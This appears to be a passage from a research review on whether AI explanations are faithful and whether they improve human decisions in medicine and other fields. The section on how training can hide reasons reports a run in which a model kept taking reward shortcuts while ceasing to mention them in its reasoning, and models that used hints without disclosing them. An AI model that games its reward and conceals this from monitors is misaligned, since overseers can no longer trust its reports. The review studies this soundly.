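When Bolla and colleagues reworded a question without changing its medical content, MedGemma kept its answer about 90% of the time, but OpenBioLLM, also a medical model, did so only 49% of the time. Pairs of models that agreed on 81% of answers shared on average only 9% of the concepts they cited. Some of that gap may exist because the models used different names for the same concept. Still, a doctor who gets the same diagnosis from two models should not assume that they reached it for the same reasons.

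### How training can hide the reasons

Developers can make this problem worse by trying to improve the text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

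According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer be based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

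The same thing could happen to a lender with good intentions. Suppose a bank notices that its model's refusal letters sometimes mention the applicant's postcode, and trains the model until they stop. The letters will look better, but the postcode may influence the decisions as much as before. To find out, the bank would have to change the postcodes on a set of applications and see whether the decisions change.

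Models can also leave hints they used out of their reasoning when training does not penalize them for mentioning those hints. According to Young, when Chen and others trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models came to use them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### What the reasoning is still good for

Researchers disagree about how much these results prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states the sceptical view in its title, but it cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits one influence may be right about all the others. Someone who changes their mind after a colleague's remark may then find good reasons of their own, and leaving out the colleague does not make those reasons false. For a refused applicant, though, the omitted influence could be the one worth contesting.

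Whether a model needs its written reasoning also depends on the task. In 2023 Lanham and others cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that this changed the answers much more on some tasks than on others. A model may identify a common disease without relying on what it writes, but need written intermediate results to calculate a drug dose in several steps. Hint tests mostly use cues that a model can follow without writing anything down, so they may test written reasoning where it is least reliable as an explanation.

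A model's written reasoning can reveal problems even if it doesn't fully reflect how the model works, and Young notes that Baker and others defend reading it for this purpose. In Young's data, the reasoning contained hint-related words in almost 88% of the cases in which a model gave the hinted answer, so an auditor who read it would have had a clue most of the time. But the auditor can't treat the absence of such clues as proof that nothing is wrong. A bank should investigate if the reasoning mentions a postcode, and it still has to test whether postcodes matter if the reasoning doesn't mention them.

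### Reasons that a reader can check

One way round the problem is to make the answer depend on the explanation. Lyu and others, whose work Young describes, have the language model translate a question into a short computer program, which calculates the answer. For a benefits claim, the program might compare the applicant's savings with the legal limit. The reasons are faithful by design, because the program produced the answer. The model can still mistranslate the question, as in Leonelli's proposal, but an official can find that mistake by reading the program. The method doesn't suit questions that nobody can write as a program, such as whether a patient seems well enough to go home.

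A language model can also describe another model's output. In Explingo, a system discussed in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns SHAP values into prose and another grades the prose on criteria including accuracy and completeness. The prose can therefore be checked against the SHAP values. But a perfect score means only that the two agree, so the prose still has all the weaknesses of the SHAP values.

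Readers can also check the sources a model cites. If a model recommends stopping a drug and cites a passage in a clinical guideline, the doctor can check that the passage exists, supports the advice and applies to this patient. A lawyer can do the same with a court judgment. These checks don't show whether the passage influenced the model, which could have produced its advice first and found a source later. The doctor may not need to know, because a sound guideline is a good reason to stop the drug however the model came to cite it.

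Checking a model's citations is less useful when the model has selected the sources. Every citation may be accurate while a newer guideline that recommends the opposite goes unmentioned, and a busy doctor is unlikely to look for it. Checking citations also does little to help someone contest a decision. If a letter correctly cites the rule on savings, the person can confirm that the office could have refused the claim on that ground, but not whether it did. Checking also takes effort, and fluent reasons may discourage it. In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, such reasons led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often.

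### Looking inside the model

If the text is unreliable, researchers can instead examine the calculations that produced it. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers while the model is still writing. Young cites a 2026 study by Boppana and others that used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then write further reasoning that does not affect it. Another study found that reasoning influences the answer less and less after the first 70–85% of the text.

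Such methods can show that a model reached its answer before writing a passage of reasoning, which no reader could tell from the words. But they don't show why it reached that answer, so a doctor could learn that the model had arrived at pneumonia by its second sentence without learning the reasons for the diagnosis.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical study that altered a model's internal numbers to see what drove its answers, or that compared those numbers with the model's written reasons. It calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test clinical reasoning.

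There is plenty of general research. In the literature survey reported in *Position*, 31% of the explainability papers dealt with human-understandable concepts, including attempts to find them inside networks, and 19% dealt with the mechanisms by which networks compute their outputs. *Position* doesn't object to studying networks for the sake of science, but it warns that a method can successfully display a model's internals without helping anyone make a decision.

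Anthropic's attempt to have Claude translate its internal numbers into readable text addresses part of this problem, since a doctor can read the result. But a language model also writes the translation, so someone has to check that it is faithful. Researchers could change the internal numbers that supposedly stand for "shadow on the left lung" and see whether the diagnosis changes. A hospital usually cannot do this with a commercial model because it has no access to the internals. It can instead remove the shadow from the written case and ask again, though an unchanged diagnosis may only mean that the other evidence was sufficient.

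## Do explanations improve decisions? How it is measured and the pooled results

Even an explanation that matched a model's calculations perfectly might not help a doctor or a loan officer decide. Several teams have pooled the results of experiments on whether explanations improve decisions.

### The standard experiment

Most recent experiments on reliance follow the same steps:

1. The participant looks at a case, such as an X-ray or a hotel review, and gives an answer.
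2. The participant sees the AI's answer. A randomly chosen half of the participants also see an explanation of it.
3. The participant keeps the first answer or changes it.
4. The researchers check the final answers against the correct ones.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Skipping the initial answer can be more realistic, since a radiologist at work may see the X-ray and the AI's marks at the same time. But then researchers don't know what the participant would have decided alone.

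Many experiments include a group that gets no AI advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who got no AI advice, people who got only the AI's predictions, and people who got predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no further benefit.

To measure what explanations contribute, a study has to compare people who get AI advice with explanations to people who get the advice without them. If the comparison is instead with people who have no AI, any improvement may come from the AI's answers alone. A company could truthfully advertise that doctors made fewer mistakes with its explainable system even if they would have done just as well without the explanations.

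### What people say about their trust

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring their decisions, but it doesn't show whether those decisions improve. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

People's ratings of their own reliance on AI also predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between these ratings and how often participants followed the advice was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the differences in how often people followed it. Participants who used the AI's explanations tended to report more reliance on it, while those who checked the underlying evidence tended to report less. Even if the ratings predicted behaviour perfectly, they would not show whether the advice was right.

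### Correct switches and correct refusals

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, which reported the experiment with hotel reviews, introduced two ratios that take the quality of the advice into account. They are easiest to state for a task with two possible answers:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
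- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays. In 20 cases she is wrong at first and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. In 10 other cases she is right at first and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. The ratios exclude the other 70 X-rays, on which she and the AI agreed from the start. Agreement on an easy X-ray doesn't show whether she relies on the AI, because she may have read it correctly herself.

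Neither ratio means much without the other, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on correct switches and 0% on correct refusals, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse. In the hotel experiment, people who saw the most influential words highlighted made more correct switches but slightly fewer correct refusals.

Other explanations have also raised one ratio and lowered the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that showed similar examples. People made more correct switches with these than with explanations that listed important features, but fewer correct refusals than people who got no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise, and the loss in correct refusals could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.

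### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Most experiments report only the share of correct final decisions. That share can go up even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right in 80% of cases, and people accept 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice:

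0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

If the AI then adds an explanation that sounds convincing but contains no useful information, people accept 80% of the advice, again whether it is right or wrong, and their accuracy rises to 68%. An explanation that helped them judge the advice would make them accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
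|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Convincing but uninformative explanation | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 60% | 72% |

The uninformative explanation raises accuracy because the AI's advice is right four times as often as it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, accuracy changes by 2*a* − 1 points for each extra percentage point of advice that people accept regardless of whether it is right. That is a gain of 0.6 points when the AI is right 80% of the time, no change when it is right half the time, and a loss below that. Diagnoses at a hospital could therefore improve after it adds explanations, then get worse if a new scanner makes the AI unreliable.

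The six extra correct decisions in every hundred still benefit patients, but the hospital could have achieved them more easily by telling its doctors that the system is usually right. Doctors who accepted everything the system suggested would be correct in 80% of cases, more than in any row of the table.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance but did not help people overrule wrong advice. It warns against reading that gain as a sign of better judgement.

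### The pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers first convert each result to a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

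Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to pool the results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They started with 393 articles but could use only nine, mostly because the others lacked a comparable measure of accuracy, a suitable design or the necessary statistics. People with explained advice did clearly better than people without AI, but not measurably better than people with unexplained advice. The second comparison used only 999 observations. They also estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could do considerable harm or considerable good depending on the setting.

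*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) tripled the number of articles to 27, which contained 33 studies. It included only experiments in which people chose between set answers, and excluded those in which the same people worked under several conditions, because they might have carried over what they learned from one condition to the next. It compared explained advice with unexplained advice across 7,706 participants, and with no help across 4,589.

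| Meta-analysis | Explained advice compared with unexplained advice | Explained advice compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |

The brackets give the 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is. With the standard deviation of 10 points assumed above, Haag's estimate means explained advice beats no help by about five percentage points, and less than one of those points comes from the explanations. The larger sample made the small effect statistically significant but hardly changed its size. Leaving out any single result didn't change the size much either.

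#### Weaker studies, larger effects

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias. The risk was higher, for example, if the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups, or if they later excluded many participants. The studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest benefits from explanations.

| Studies comparing explained with unexplained advice | Effect | 95% interval |
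|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag calls the effect in the middle risk group significant, but its interval includes zero, so that row is best read with caution, though the overall trend doesn't depend on it. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer significant. The comparison with no help showed no such trend across risk groups, which suggests that the benefit of the AI's advice is more robust than the benefit of explaining it. A standard test found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

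The differences between the three explanation types in the lower half of the table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). They therefore give a designer little reason to prefer feature attributions, even though theirs is the only interval above zero. Haag suspects that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type.

Haag's analysis measures accuracy, so it can't separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept advice. Even the gain of 0.09 may come partly from people agreeing more often with systems that were usually right. The analysis also doesn't cover other possible benefits, such as faster decisions or learning that helps in later cases, or whether an affected person can use an explanation to contest a decision.

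#### Better than the person or the AI alone?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (pooled effect size 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.23).

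Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

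AI explanations made no significant difference, and the paper recommends that researchers put less effort into studying them. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it comes largely from comparing experiments with explanations to other experiments without them, and those may differ in many other ways. Haag's estimate comes from comparing groups within the same experiments.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a more favourable result, but the same caution applies. AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the gain is measured against people working without AI, and the team calls the finding exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks.

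#### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such experiments underestimate what people and AI can achieve together. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants could hardly learn when to believe the AI's explanations.

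Ten of the 74 papers included groups that got such feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). This comparison includes only 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. The pattern may also not hold in workplaces where feedback is slow or incomplete. A loan officer, for example, never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

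Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance took into account how people's reliance changes with use. An average over one session cannot show whether a doctor learns over months which outputs to doubt or stops reading the explanations altogether.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

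The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with the same design. All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas responsible for a low score.

In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, with about ten seconds for each. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of images with defects or lesions that people caught and the share of normal images they passed. Someone who passed every image would score 50%.

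| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers improved in every respect without spending longer on each image. They followed more of the right advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, which is what an informative explanation should help people do. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

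The radiologists' gain is harder to interpret. With the heatmaps, they raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions. They accepted about 10 percentage points more of the right advice, but also about 7 points more of the wrong advice. A convincing but uninformative explanation would produce a similar pattern, and the radiologists gained mainly because the AI was usually right. Heatmaps improved performance in both experiments, as the paper reports, but people got clearly better at judging the advice only in the factory experiment.

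Even there, the evidence on wrong advice is limited. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only about five of the 200 circuit boards and about five of the 50 X-rays. Other mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

The factory experiment differed from most others in several ways. Its participants were experienced, whereas 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people. The task and the explanation were both visual. Most importantly, workers could check the heatmap immediately, because they had a picture of a faultless board next to the one under inspection and the heatmap marked where the two seemed to differ. They could look at a highlighted spot to see whether a component was missing, and ignore the highlight if it was only a speck of dust.

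A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without the lesion. The heatmap shows where to look, but deciding whether the shadow there is a lesion takes the same skill as before. No one in either experiment needed to understand how the model worked. The heatmap helped the factory workers by directing them to evidence they could judge for themselves. The result supports using explanations this way, but it is weak evidence on whether a list of SHAP values would help with a loan application.

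### Revealing the advice in stages

Comparing groups shows the average effect of an explanation, but not when a particular person changes their mind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore split each decision into stages in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students puzzles with one panel missing from a grid of shapes. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

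| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation increased their confidence without improving their accuracy. A survey after the experiment might have found that students valued the explanations, but it would not have shown that the explanations had failed to improve their answers. In a hospital, the extra confidence could do harm if it led a doctor to skip a further test.

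With only 27 students, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The order of the stages may also have reduced the explanations' effect, because students had already committed to an answer twice before they saw one. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 100 students saw the advice and any explanation together. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written explanations or heatmaps to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

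A third experiment, which used logic questions from the US law school admission test and had 20 students in each group, produced quite different results. The researchers chose questions on which the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right six times out of ten.

| | AI's answer only | With an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | With an explanation by a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% |
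| Wrong advice corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% |
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% |

The students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the AI alone, which would have scored 60%. About 16 of the 24 percentage points they gained came from following correct advice more often and 8 from correcting wrong advice more often, so greater agreement can't account for the whole improvement. A reader can check a written explanation of a written argument line by line, much as the factory workers could check a marked spot on a circuit board. Still, the students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The puzzle and logic-question experiments also used different models and explanations, so they cannot show which difference made the explanations useful.

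## Experiments with doctors and medical students

Doctors can rarely check an AI's explanation as easily as the students could check ChatGPT-5's reasoning on logic questions. Several recent experiments tested how doctors and medical students respond to explanations, mostly from language models, when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Right and wrong advice both gain weight

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital for *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. For each of 15 short cases, the students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw GPT-4o's advice and divided the points again. A random half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. For a 68-year-old man who had previously had a heart attack, for example, GPT-4o used his cholesterol values to justify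 a statin. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions without help. Better answers earned the students more money and increased a donation to patients.

The table shows the average share of points that students gave the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right**, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
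| Student right at first | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| **AI wrong**, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong at first | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. They helped most when students had started with the wrong drug and got correct advice, and hurt most when students had started with the right drug and got wrong advice. But even without an explanation, students who had started with the right drug and got wrong advice ended with only 35.7% of their points on the right drug, so the advice alone probably did much of the damage.

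Some students saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that this format made explanations more harmful, because explanations of wrong advice lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points and the other students' scores by 3.1. Given the size of the groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. Among students who saw an explanation of wrong advice, those shown probabilities still gave the right drug a larger share of their points (11.6%) than those shown a single drug (7.3%).

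*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among lay people. The study came from MIT, Stanford, Columbia and other institutions, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. The 623 participants judged whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. All participants saw its prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, from their answers without AI.

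| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations from a version of GPT-4 that can read images raised participants' accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when it was wrong. They rarely described features absent from the photo. More often, they applied vague criteria, such as one half of a mole not matching the other, to features that were only partly present. Participants found it hard to tell good explanations from poor ones. When the AI was right, they did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heatmap.

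In a smaller trial, reported in EndoAI (2026), 111 medical students answered 25 exam-style questions with no explanation, correct AI explanations or deliberately misleading ones. The misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while the correct ones brought no significant improvement. However, students without explanations got only 21% right, about what they would get by guessing among five options. The trial is therefore better evidence about people who lack the knowledge to answer the questions than about doctors working on familiar problems.

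### What an average gain can hide

Across all of Khanna and colleagues' cases, explanations helped:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

If both effects stayed the same for a better or worse AI, explanations would do as much harm as good when the AI was right in a share *a* of cases such that *a* × 6.3 = (1 − *a*) × 4.9, which gives *a* = 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. Above that share, they would help overall. For the lay people judging moles, the same calculation, comparing written explanations with the prediction alone, gives about 58%. Few hospitals would buy a system that was right so rarely, so by this measure explanations look like a safe choice.

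However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The mistakes explanations prevent might mostly involve a drug that works a little less well, while the ones they cause might include drugs that are dangerous for the patient. With Khanna and colleagues' figures, explanations do more harm than good if the average mistake they cause is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as the average mistake they prevent, because 0.73 × 6.3 is about 3.5 times 0.27 × 4.9. Explanations also harm different patients from the ones they help. If the AI fails mainly on unusual cases, explanations would mainly harm patients with unusual illnesses while helping everyone else.

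In the skin study, AI assistance raised lay people's accuracy by 6.1 points overall, but by about 11 points on harmless moles, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. The AI therefore seems to have mostly helped people avoid unnecessary appointments, and done little to help them recognise melanomas, which can kill if missed.

Khanna and colleagues also estimate that explaining every AI-assisted diagnosis in the world would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and that explaining only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. Their model assumes 500 million diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error, and applies the effects they measured in students choosing drugs. No one has observed these savings, and the arithmetic has problems. A 3.3-point gain on 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 each comes to about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure.

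The comparison between the two policies is also flawed. The higher figure applies the 4.7-point gain among the less competent half to all doctors. Averaged over all doctors, the gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining to everyone. The experiment may still justify testing selective explanations, but this calculation doesn't show that they would be worth more.

### Does expertise protect?

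Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians. The physicians saw photos of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, a much harder task than telling melanomas from moles. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu comments that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the physicians, since they could test an explanation against what they already knew.

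This may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so wrong advice could not have lowered it by 21 points, as it did for lay people.

The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and found more of them among the students. But the AI was wrong in only two or three of each person's 12 cases, so a student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the diseases in those cases would also count as deferential.

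Khanna and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the scores of the best quarter of students by 10 points (from 25.5% to 15.5%) and those of the weakest quarter by only 2.6 points (from 9.2% to 6.6%). The stronger students knew more of the right answers, so there were more that a persuasive explanation could lead them to abandon. The comparison was exploratory, the groups were small, and all the participants were students. But it suggests that knowledge helps people spot a bad explanation, while also giving them more correct answers to lose if they don't spot it.

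HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians in the skin study performed best with the prediction alone, which the data don't establish. In the December 2025 version of the study, physicians gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27). The physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, especially if it came with a written explanation. With the explanation, the deferential share rose by 19 points, although this measure has the weakness described earlier.

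### True statements that support a wrong diagnosis

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) assessed both whether an AI's advice was right and how good its explanation was, while studies often assess only the advice. In the experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each saw 80 chest X-rays. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants got no explanation for 20 images, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for 20. Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct. Medical correctness is different from faithfulness, because a statement can be true of the patient without having influenced the AI.

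Averaged over all images, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. What mattered was whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice:

| | Mostly correct explanation | Mostly incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Match: supports the right answer | Mismatch: casts doubt on the right answer |
| AI wrong | Mismatch: supports the wrong answer | Match: exposes the error |

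When they matched, participants who saw both a heatmap and a text were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. When they didn't match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. An explanation can correctly describe a pale area in the lung and still lead a doctor to the wrong cause. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants who saw its explanation, which the radiologists had rated highly, tended to agree with it.

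Written explanations alone were the riskiest. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet they liked the written explanations best, and they judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although all versions were equally accurate.

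A hospital can't ensure that right advice comes with good explanations and wrong advice with bad ones, because it would have to know in advance which advice was wrong. Kayser and colleagues note, however, that explanations of wrong advice usually contain less correct information. They chose their images to make explanations of every quality appear about equally often, so mismatches between the quality of the advice and of its explanation may be less common in ordinary use than in their study.

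Citations can mislead in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The next table covers only the cases where either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

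| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | None did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the passages seemed not to support the AI's answer, the physicians almost never gave up a right answer of their own. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Requiring the physicians to read and rate every passage was therefore not enough to prevent these errors, and few physicians would do that much checking on a busy ward.

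Those 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they don't show that the passages changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already partly persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, so the citations' contribution to the overall gain is unknown. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the question again.

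### Better explanations or better answers?

The most encouraging result for written explanations comes from an experiment with 101 US radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others got GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

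| | Brief answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Right diagnosis followed, when the explanation was also right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, when the explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. This is plausible when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, because radiologists who saw the list followed most of the wrong diagnoses. A list may make people less likely to think of a disease that isn't on it. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw the brief answer.

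Part of their 7.2-point advantage over the brief-answer group must have another source. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for several of those points. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases on which all three versions were right or all were wrong, no significant benefit remained, though this also removed many of the cases where advice could matter most. The experiment is good evidence that the form of the advice matters, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning itself helped.

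Radiologists rated all three forms about equally helpful, even though their accuracy differed.

### Confidence that fits the answer, or doesn't

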